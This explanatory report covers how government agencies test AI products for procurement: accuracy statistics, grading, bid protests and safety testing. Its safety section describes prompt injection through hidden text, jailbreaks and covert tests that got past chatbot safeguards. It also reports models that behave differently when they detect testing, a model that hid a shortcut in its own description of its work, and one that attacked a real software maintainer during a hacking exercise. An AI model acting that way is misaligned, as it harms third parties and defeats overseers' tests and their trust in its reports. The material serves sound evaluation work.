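With both vendors tested on the same 200 files, B leads by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the products could be equally accurate, but the test hasn't shown that they are. To show that, the agency would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say 3 points, and then find that the whole interval fell within 3 points of zero.

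GAO's standard of a reasonable, documented comparison doesn't demand a statistically significant result, so the source selection authority has several defensible choices.

A buyer can find no meaningful difference in accuracy and choose the cheaper product, unless another factor separates them. In the decision reviewed in GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the Army found "no meaningful distinction" between two companies' past performance, although Trax had more top ratings on its main example. GAO accepted this finding because both records were good. In GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), a Defense Department agency declined to pay more for a vendor whose ratings only equalled the winner's.

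The authority can also pay more because of other differences, if it explains them. The Army chose Southwest Range Services at $449.4 million over Trax at $420.0 million, citing specific advantages in staffing and continuity of operations. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reported that earlier in 2026 Trax had beaten a lower offer of $725 million from Southwest Range because of Trax's advantages in management. GAO upheld both awards. In the medical-records purchase, B's errors might be less serious than A's, for example because B misses old injuries while A misses cancers.

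Paying for the uncertain lead itself is riskier but could still be reasonable. If the system will summarise 100,000 files, a 4-point lead means 4,000 more correct summaries, at $500 each. The true lead could also be zero or twice as large. An official who thinks wrongful denials are very harmful might accept that risk, but should record the range as well as the best estimate, because A's lawyers could easily challenge a decision that called B "proven" to be more accurate.

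If the solicitation allows it, the agency could instead test both products on more files. It could also state in the solicitation how it will treat close scores. That would make the choice more predictable, but the agency would then have to follow the rule even when the result looked wrong.

### Human graders

These calculations assume that the graders mark each summary correctly. Experts can disagree about whether "raised blood sugar" covers a diagnosis of diabetes, or whether a summary should include a condition that a later doctor ruled out. The agency needs a written rule for such cases before the test. If graders find a gap in the rules during grading, they should fill it without checking which vendor benefits, then regrade every affected summary.

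Graders who know that a summary came from the expensive product, or from the company they already work with, may grade it more leniently. Someone outside the grading team can replace vendor names with codes, put all the summaries in the same layout and shuffle them. Graders may still recognize a product by its style, which the agency can check by asking them afterwards to guess which vendor's product wrote each summary. Blind grading won't work for a live demonstration, but evaluators can often save the outputs and have other people grade them later.

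Each grader should mark every vendor's summary of a given file, so that a strict grader doesn't end up marking mostly one vendor's work. Two graders should also score some of the summaries independently, to show how much the result depends on who does the marking. Raw agreement can flatter them. Suppose they agree on 90% of the summaries and each passes 85%. Two people passing summaries at random at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

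(0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no official pass mark, but if kappa were low on the sample files, the agency would know that its scoring rules were unclear while it could still fix them.

Careful grading takes time. Three vendors and 500 files produce 1,500 summaries. At 20 minutes each, grading them all once takes 500 hours.

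### AI models as graders

An AI model could mark the same summaries in a few hours. But AI graders can favour longer answers, the answer presented first, or text from a similar model. Marking each summary separately against the answer key removes the order bias but not the other two.

A grader that makes the same kinds of mistake with every vendor mostly shrinks the differences between their scores. Suppose it passes 98% of correct summaries and 30% of wrong ones. If vendor B's true accuracy is 86% and vendor A's is 82%, their scores will be about 88.5% and 85.8%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.7. A bias towards one vendor is worse. If A writes longer summaries and the grader passes 45% of its wrong ones, A's score also rises to about 88.5% and B's lead disappears.

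The agency can measure such errors by having experts mark a random sample of each vendor's summaries without seeing the AI's grades. It can then correct each vendor's score:

true accuracy = (reported score − share of wrong summaries passed) ÷ (share of right summaries passed − share of wrong summaries passed)

For A, this gives (0.885 − 0.45) ÷ (0.98 − 0.45), or 82%. The correction adds more uncertainty. If the experts' sample contained only 40 of A's wrong summaries, the 45% figure would have a standard error of about 8 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* also cites a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit. An agency could need a similar method to enforce a minimum accuracy in the contract.

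For an award decision, it would be safer to have the AI flag possible errors and experts confirm each one. The experts should also check a random sample of summaries that the AI passed, because the AI will miss some errors.

### A record that connects scores to summaries

If a vendor disputes its 82%, a reviewer should be able to go from that figure to the list of 200 results, from there to any summary marked wrong, and then to the page of the medical file that shows the error. Besides the saved summaries, files and settings, the agency should keep, for each result:

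- the scoring rule that the grader applied, with the page that supports the grade
- each grader's original mark, and the reason for any later change
- for an AI grader, its version, instructions and full response

It should also save the spreadsheet or program that turned the marks into scores.

Courts also expect agencies to explain their evaluations. In a January 2026 case, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the Army hadn't explained its technical evaluation well enough for a judge to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

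### Did an AI evaluate the proposals?

Some vendors now allege that agencies use AI to judge proposals. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, no specific federal procurement rule governs how agencies may do this. No ruling has settled the question yet either.

In its protest over cloud services for the federal background-check system, Salient CRGT alleged that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the offers. Salient didn't respond to that point, so in January 2026 GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it. GAO denied the rest of the protest. Even with top ratings, Salient's offer would have cost about $78 million more than the winner's.

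Trax's lawsuit over the White Sands Missile Range contract is better supported, though its claim that an AI tool invented references to its proposal is still an allegation. The Army conceded that it had mistakenly assigned Trax a weakness for planning to "mirror" the range's organisational structure when reassigning existing staff. Trax told GAO that its proposal had used the word once, in a different section. In a May 2026 decision that doesn't mention AI, GAO denied the protest because the source selection authority hadn't relied on the weakness when comparing the two companies.

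In its complaint, Trax calls the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked. The Army has said the source selection authority didn't use AI, but Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did. Trax argues this matters because the authority simply adopted the board's findings.

An invented reference doesn't prove that an AI wrote it. People make similar mistakes, as in the Amentum ruling, where evaluators faulted a vendor for an answer that GAO couldn't find on the recording. Trax must also show that the error mattered. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* quotes Trax's complaint, which claims a "reasonable possibility" of a different award, given the $29.4 million price difference. GAO uses that standard, but the court usually requires a substantial chance. The Army declined to comment for Defense One's August 6, 2026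 report, and no ruling appears to have been published since.

If the case survives a motion to dismiss, Trax may be able to get evidence of how the Army used AI. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that an evaluation will look arbitrary if the agency can't document that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's work. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues that AI output probably can't replace the documented, independent judgment the FAR requires.

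Some agencies may not keep that evidence. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command solicitation that told vendors it might use AI to summarise proposals and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make all final judgments, but the tool's report data would be "not saved". If the tool invented a weakness and an evaluator copied it into the official report, a losing vendor might never be able to show where it came from. The law firm suggests that vendors ask in their debriefings about any use of AI.

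## How can evaluators test claims about safety?

A sealed test of 500 medical files can show roughly how often a system misses a diagnosis. It reveals little about failures that happen once in 2,000 files or only when someone tries to cause them, and vendors' safety claims are usually about such failures.

A safety claim is a claim that a specified harmful behaviour is rare under specified conditions. Suppose a claimant uploads a doctor's letter with hidden white-on-white text that tells the system to describe every condition as severe. When the target is an AI agent, NIST calls this kind of attack agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. A vendor might claim that hidden instructions alter fewer than one summary in 1,000. To test that, evaluators need to know which version of the product the vendor means, what an attacker may put in a file and how many tries the attacker gets. A promise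 that the product is "secure against manipulation" doesn't specify any of these.

An accuracy figure is an average over ordinary files, and it should still be about right next year if the files and the product change little. But a hijacking rate can rise suddenly, because an attacker who finds wording that works will reuse it and may tell others. A product can also score well on safety by refusing too much. A system that refused to summarise any file with odd formatting would rarely follow a hidden instruction, so evaluators also have to count refusals on harmless files.

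### What a clean result can prove

Suppose evaluators plant hidden instructions in 300 files and none of them works. If such attacks really succeed at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The evaluators can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the upper limit is:

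1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Evaluators would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to support the vendor's claim that the attack succeeds fewer than one time in 1,000. A test of 300 trials would show no successes 74% of the time if the true rate were one in 1,000, and 22% of the time if it were five times higher. One success in 300 trials would disprove a claim that the attack never works, but it would raise the upper limit on the success rate only to about 1.6%, from 1% with no successes.

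The formula assumes independent trials, so testing 30 wordings of the same instruction in each of ten files would provide much less evidence than testing 300 unrelated attacks. Running more trials also cannot cover an attack that nobody thought of.

Attackers can also try more than once. An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail if an evaluator tries it once, but in 100 independent attempts it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). NIST advises that measuring success over several attempts may give more realistic results. The 87% would be too high if the attack always worked on 2% of files and never on the rest, because repeating it on the same file would not help. It would also be too high if the vendor suspended the attacker's account after a few tries. Hiding text in claim files gets around suspension, since each attempt could come from a different claimant.

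### What vendors disclose

The easiest evidence to get is the model or system card that OMB tells agencies to request in its disclosure rules. The card may include the vendor's own safety tests, but developers don't always publish any. The Chinese company Z.ai advertised the coding skills of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 but, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reported no results on hijacking, safeguards against misuse or cyber capability.

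Where a card does give a safety result, the buyer should ask which attacks the vendor tried and which safeguards were running. Some safeguards are part of the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Others are separate filters that block a request or an answer. CAISI switched off the separate filters on the US models when it measured capability and left them on when it measured safety. Its report gives Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 38% on a test of exploiting software flaws. That score is for a version the public can't use, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the product is.

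### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI's published evaluations are the most useful outside evidence for a buyer because they describe the tests in some detail. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid attacks in them and recorded whether the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

The first part used 31 attacks already published online, with four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each model and combination of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, so that a lucky choice wouldn't inflate the result. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

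In the second part, an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. The ranking is tentative because this part covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. Still, a buyer who relied on the public attacks might have missed the difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed US models.

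CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around safeguards). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no obviously malicious purpose. The refusals seem to have depended heavily on how CAISI framed the request.

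Small tests are much better at exposing frequent failures than at ruling out rare ones. If a model complies with all ten malicious requests in a test, evaluators can be 95% confident that its true compliance rate on similar requests is at least 74%. If it refuses all 30 requests in a larger test, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the same confidence level.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a model can answer a dangerous request without giving useful help. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

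An earlier evaluation found larger differences. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four US models. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The second result is easier for a buyer to use because it gives the actual rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and an agency might accept a 1% rate but not a 5% rate.

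These results may not hold for other configurations of the model. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. It warns that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on security. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, even if those safeguards performed well in a test.

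GAO has also tested safeguards as an auditor. For its *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators posing as ordinary users sought help planning an attack from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals or account suspensions, but got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. The tests disprove any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined user, but they can't help a buyer choose among the platforms, because GAO gave each one only one of two scenarios and concealed which was which.

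### Attacking the product before buying it

An agency has to do its own adversarial testing, or red-teaming, on the product it would buy, with the same filters, instructions and tools that staff will use. It can't learn from a general report whether, for example, hidden text will alter its medical summaries.

For this purchase, evaluators could copy 300 sealed files and add a hidden instruction to each copy. Every product would summarise both versions several times, because a generative model's summaries vary even when the file is the same. Graders who don't know which version a summary came from would then look for changes that match the instruction. Evaluators could also use the clean versions to measure how often each product refuses a harmless file.

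NIST advises evaluators to adapt their attacks, since a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses. It also advises them to look at the results for each malicious task separately, because an average can hide a serious problem. For example, a product that never exaggerates a condition but often obeys an instruction to delete one might have a fairly low overall rate of successful attacks.

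Adapting attacks to each product makes it harder to treat vendors equally. If evaluators spend three days attacking one product and an afternoon attacking another, the first vendor has a good basis for a protest. The agency could reduce this risk by describing the procedure in the solicitation and running the same fixed set of attacks on every product. It could then give the same testers the same number of hours on each product to devise new attacks. It should record every attempt, including the failures, because the number of successful attacks means little without the number tried.

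Testing can do harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered that models in its hacking exercises had acted against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. An agency should likewise attack a copy of the product that can't reach live claims or the internet.

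Limiting what the product can do often takes less work than measuring how often it misbehaves. A system that can only read a file and return a summary can't email the file to a stranger, even if it reads a hidden instruction to do so. Evaluators would still need trials to test for the remaining harms, such as an altered summary.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result overstates how safe the product is in real use.

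By 2025, researchers had clear evidence that models could distinguish tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) quotes a finding by Needham and colleagues that models have "a reasonably good sense" of whether an interaction is real. It also notes that when researchers ask a model whether it is being tested, the question itself hints that it is.

Evaluators can look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, it separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score comes from whichever layer of the model worked best, so it may be slightly too high. A model's internal activity may reflect the difference even when its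 answer doesn't mention it, so an evaluator who searches the saved outputs for remarks about testing could miss some cases.

Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to recognize when they are being tested) to nearly the level of US models in a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro generated a comment that the scenario it was working on was probably fictional.

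Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and researchers have measured quite different effects. In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs with no warning, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an agency that announced its test in the prompt could have measured about a fifth of Fable 5.2's true rate.

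The same author found that in some runs Fable 5.2's description of its solution didn't match its code. The mismatch hid the shortcut so well that the author at first suspected a bug in the grading. Evaluators should therefore check what a product did rather than rely on its description of what it did.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite effect when they studied how agents responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in models that most often guessed the purpose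 wrongly. These results suggest that a strange-looking test can make a safe product look unsafe.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A buyer can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a product look better than it is, or correct for it with a fixed adjustment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

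When UK AISI replayed its hacking incident in a simulation, it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The newer models may be safer, or they may have been reacting to the test, and evaluators can't tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

A bad result is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a vendor's product follows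 hidden instructions in an agency's test, the vendor shouldn't be able to dismiss the weakness by arguing that the model knew the files were fake.

The agency can make its test harder to recognise by using real files, scattering the attacks among ordinary work and leaving out any mention of testing. It can also run some of the files twice, once with an added line saying that this is a test. If the failure rate changes, the agency knows that the product behaves differently when told it is being tested. If the rate stays the same, the product may behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test even without the added line. Only monitoring after the award can show how the product behaves in real use.

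### GSA's tests of Grok

GSA's review of xAI's model Grok shows how little the public may learn about a government safety test. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an NPR story that Senator Warren's office cited in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Two months later, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy 18 months of access to Grok for $0.42.

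GSA tested the model. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had developed a red-teaming method with several performance measures and standards for evaluating harm. GSA was studying how well models resist attacks and whether they spread hate speech. A new safety team evaluated models for different tasks, and the agency approved them in "families".

A GSA official later told FedScoop that the team had tested Grok 4 for systemic biases and tried to find the root cause of its safety problems. The team gave its results to the "CDO's office" (apparently the chief data officer's), which decided that agencies could use the model within the safety team's guidelines. The official said GSA was still monitoring the model.

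These accounts describe a process and an outcome, but another agency would also need the number of prompts, the failure rates and the guidelines to judge how demanding the test was. A critic in Lawfare complains that the public can't see the results of such tests or which "government versions" of models the vendors have supplied.

Futurism later wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal, that GSA viewed Grok as too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database adds that a Pentagon AI office had declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. People familiar with the matter said the reasons included weak guardrails and too little red-teaming by xAI. Most of these sources were anonymous and gave no test scores, so their account is no easier to check than GSA's.

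Approving Grok is consistent with having concerns about it, since GSA could have judged the model acceptable for drafting emails but unsuitable for sensitive decisions. In the medical summaries, a sycophantic model might accept a claimant's description of an illness that the doctors had ruled out. An agency considering Grok for that work should ask GSA for its test results and then run its own tests for sycophancy.

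### Pre-release tests and outside audits

The government can sometimes test a model before the public can use it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House finished the framework in August but decided not to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

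A civilian agency buying software therefore can't tell from public documents what the government tests, or whether buyers may see the results. The disability agency could ask, but it would be unwise to plan an evaluation that depends on getting an answer. Even a full report would describe the model before release, without the vendor's medical software.

CAISI may also stop issuing public reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others think the move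 could bring it more prominence and money. The center could continue its work under the agreement with GSA announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), and agencies might still benefit from that work without public reports.

Outside audits are a newer source of evidence. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

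None of these deadlines requires a company to show its customers what the auditors find. Hiring an auditor by December 31 also doesn't mean the audit will be finished by then. An audit of a company's controls can confirm that staff follow the safety procedures without measuring how often a product follows instructions in hidden text.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but it is a fair question for a buyer. If a vendor offers an audit report, the agency should find out who paid for it, which version and safeguards it covered, and whether the auditor ran tests or only reviewed documents.

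### Why vendors limit access

A vendor may have good reasons to refuse some requests. A model without its safeguards is dangerous if handled carelessly, and the UK incident showed that the danger exists even with expert testers. Publishing successful attacks would help people copy them. Internal filters and training methods can be trade secrets, which GSA's revised draft clause exempts. Supporting a test also takes engineers' time, which a vendor may not want to spend on a contract it might lose.

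AI companies have given specialists a good deal of access to their models and safeguards. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave UK government testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed and internal policy guidance. Anthropic gave US and UK researchers access to its models at several stages of development and to its system for detecting jailbreaks. These arrangements weaken the argument that confidentiality makes deep testing impossible. But few agencies could safely handle a model without guardrails or would learn much from one, so the arrangements don't show that every agency should get the same access.

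Most buyers need only an account with the product as sold and written permission to attack it. Without that permission, the vendor might suspend the account during testing, as happened in GAO's covert tests. The agency can offer to keep successful attacks confidential until the vendor has fixed the flaws they exposed, while recording the number of attempts and the failure rate in its evaluation. A vendor that refuses such a test can still compete if the solicitation doesn't require one, but the evaluators would have little reason to give its safety claims much credit.

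## Does fear of a protest make agencies test less?

Every test gives a losing vendor something to dispute. If the agency buying medical summaries grades 1,500 of them, the losing vendor's lawyers can look for mistakes in any of those grades. An agency that only reads proposals has far fewer judgments to defend, so an official who fears a protest might prefer not to test.

Fear of a protest could weaken an evaluation. The agency might replace a sealed test with a checklist of features, choose the lowest-price method where the rules allow it, or buy through a route that vendors can't easily challenge. But fear could also improve the test, because an official who expects lawyers to read the file has a reason to publish clear criteria, give graders written rules and save every summary. In the demonstration cases, the agencies GAO ruled against were mostly those that couldn't explain their findings.

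The two effects can occur together. An agency might write very clear criteria and keep an excellent record of the evaluation, but use a test so easy that it doesn't distinguish between the products.

Whether fear of a protest discourages testing depends largely on who has to deal with the protest. Suppose a test of 500 files raises the chance of a forced re-evaluation by two percentage points, and the protest and re-evaluation together take 300 days. The test then adds an expected delay of six days, which is worth accepting to learn that one product misses many more diagnoses than another. But if the protest happens, the official running the purchase has to deal with all 300 days, and will probably get little credit if the better product prevents wrongful denials years later.

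### How often protests succeed

In the year to September 30, 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases (GAO 2025). Of these, 1,617 were protests, and the rest were claims for costs or requests to reconsider a ruling. GAO decided 380 cases on the merits and sustained 53, or 14%. Yet 52% of protesters got some relief.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Merits decisions | Sustained | Sustain rate | Protesters who got some relief |
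|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The jump in 2023 came from an unusually large number of protests against a single procurement, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025).

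The sustain rate counts only cases that GAO decided on the merits. The relief rate, which GAO calls the effectiveness rate, also counts cases in which the agency took corrective action before a ruling. If the 52% applies to all 1,676 protests that GAO closed in fiscal 2025, about 870 brought some relief, and more than 800 of those ended in corrective action. Relief can be modest, since an agency might re-evaluate the proposals and choose the same winner.

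The 52% could mean that most protesters have a real complaint, as lawyers who defend the protest system often argue, or that agencies fear protests. An agency may take corrective action to fix a serious mistake, but one that has made no such mistake may still prefer a quick re-evaluation to weeks of legal work. GAO notes that agencies do not have to report their reasons for corrective action, and don't, so nobody can tell how many of the 800 had each motive.

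GAO reported on November 23, 2026, that agencies followed all its recommendations in fiscal 2026 and that it decided every protest on time. However, a government shutdown closed GAO for 43 days from October 1, 2025, and GAO extended the deadlines of the 249 cases then open by up to 43 days. An agency with a contract on hold could therefore have waited 143 days for a ruling instead of 100.

Few purchases draw a protest. Stacy Hadeka, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, cites a GAO figure in Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop* (2026) that vendors protest about 1.5% of defence procurements, or about 15 in every 1,000. If those 15 protests did as well as the government-wide average, about eight would bring some relief, and GAO would sustain one at most.

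The risk of a protest is almost certainly higher than this average for a large AI contract, because a vendor can more easily justify the cost of lawyers after losing a $300 million contract than after losing a $300,000 one. At least four vendors protested after losing USCIS competitions that included coding challenges.

Protest filings at GAO have fallen 39% since their 2016 peak, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, but that doesn't necessarily mean officials have less to fear. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the latest drop to fewer contract awards. Crowell & Moring mentions anecdotal reports that vendors increasingly go straight to the Court of Federal Claims, and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* found that protests there had increased.

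### What agencies lose on

GAO's most common grounds for sustaining protests in fiscal 2025 were an unreasonable technical evaluation, an unreasonable cost or price evaluation, and the unreasonable rejection of a proposal. According to Crowell & Moring, flawed technical evaluation has been among the most common grounds in each of the past ten years, while inadequate documentation has been among them only twice.

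The technical evaluation category covers both product tests and judgments about written proposals, and GAO doesn't report how many of the flawed evaluations involved a test. Officials therefore can't tell from the list whether testing a product is riskier than reading a proposal, though a nervous official could take it as a warning against testing. The third ground, which is new to the list, is a reason to be careful with pass-or-fail tests that eliminate a vendor.

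In one of the 53 sustained protests, the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. It was buying portable satellite terminals, which needed certification to use a military satellite network. A vendor asked whether the terminals had to be certified already when vendors submitted their proposals, and the Air Force said yes. ATP Gov offered a certified product for $300.2 million, but the Air Force chose iGov, which offered one for $180.2 million that needed a modification and then a new certification.

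ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known certification could come later. In its letter to Congress, GAO argues that the Air Force could have held a more effective competition by asking for what it actually needed. This supports the view that protests encourage clearer criteria. An agency that tells AI vendors its test will require page references, then chooses a product without them, makes much the same mistake.

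The Air Force faced few consequences, though. ATP hadn't protested within five days of its debriefing, which would have paused the contract, so iGov kept working during the protest. The Air Force then refused to re-evaluate the proposals because of the cost and delay, and agreed to pay only ATP's protest costs. An agency could learn from this to write more accurate requirements, but it could also learn that a protest does it little harm if the contract isn't paused.

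Simple criteria don't always protect an agency from protests either. Hadeka describes a 2025 ruling in which GAO sustained a protest by the Mission Essential Group because the Air Force had not met the legal conditions for using the lowest-price method. An agency that chose this method for an AI service to avoid arguments about quality could face a protest before it received any proposals.

### What researchers have measured

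The most direct evidence that fear weakens evaluations comes from *Federal Bid Protests* (Hawkins, Yoder and Gravier, 2016), a survey of 350 people who work in government contracting. Those who feared a protest more also reported more compromised technical evaluations, longer purchases, higher transaction costs and less authority for the contracting officer. People tended to be less afraid if they had more experience of source selection or enough time for the purchase.

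This is what the first hypothesis predicts, but the survey can't establish that fear was the cause. The same people reported both their fear and the quality of the evaluation, and a pessimistic respondent might answer both questions negatively. Lack of time could also explain part of the pattern, since rushed officials have more reason to fear a protest and are more likely to skip steps whether or not they fear one. A "compromised" evaluation may also still have included a test.

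Other research deals more with the protest system than with testing. *Understanding and Mitigating Protests of Department of Defense Acquisition Contracts* (Maser and Thompson, 2010) drew on interviews and recommended better communication between agencies and vendors, including better debriefings. Interviews can show how officials think about protests, but they are a poor way to estimate how many evaluations change as a result.

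Congress asked for a larger study, which the research organisation RAND published in 2018 as *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements*. The researchers analysed defence protests from fiscal 2008 to 2016 and spoke to people in government and industry. Defence officials were generally unhappy with the system and thought it gave vendors too much power to delay contracts, while companies saw it as a healthy check. Yet vendors had protested less than 0.3% of defence contracts. The 1.5% that Hadeka cites is much higher, probably because the two figures count contracts differently, but both suggest that protests are uncommon.

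RAND measured how often vendors protested and what happened next, but not what officials would have done if nobody could protest, which is the comparison needed to answer this question. If agencies prevent protests by avoiding risky tests, the avoidance won't appear in protest statistics.

The best-known defence of the protest system is *Bid Protests: The Costs Are Real, But the Benefits Outweigh Them* (2013), by Daniel Gordon, who had led GAO's protest work and then the White House office for procurement policy. Gordon argued that protests are a cheap form of oversight, because vendors look for errors that the government would otherwise have to pay auditors to find. Swets, for example, repeated VA's database searches at its own expense and found that VA's click counts were wrong. Gordon also thought that officials overestimate how common protests are. If so, accurate statistics might reduce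 their fear without any change in the law.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of protest risk on product testing, but a recent change in the law might allow one. An agency can place an order under a large existing contract without a new open competition, and vendors can protest the order at GAO only if it is worth more than a set amount. In December 2024, Congress raised that threshold for defence orders from $25 million to $35 million, while the civilian threshold stayed at $10 million. With some exceptions, vendors can no longer protest defence orders worth between $25 million and $35 million at GAO, but they can still protest civilian orders of the same size.

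Researchers could compare the share of orders in that range that involved a product test, before and after the change:

effect = (defence after − defence before) − (civilian after − civilian before)

Suppose the share rose from 20% to 26% in defence and from 20% to 22% in civilian agencies. The estimated effect would be four percentage points, which would suggest that the possibility of a protest had been discouraging tests. A negative estimate would suggest that the possibility of a protest had been encouraging them.

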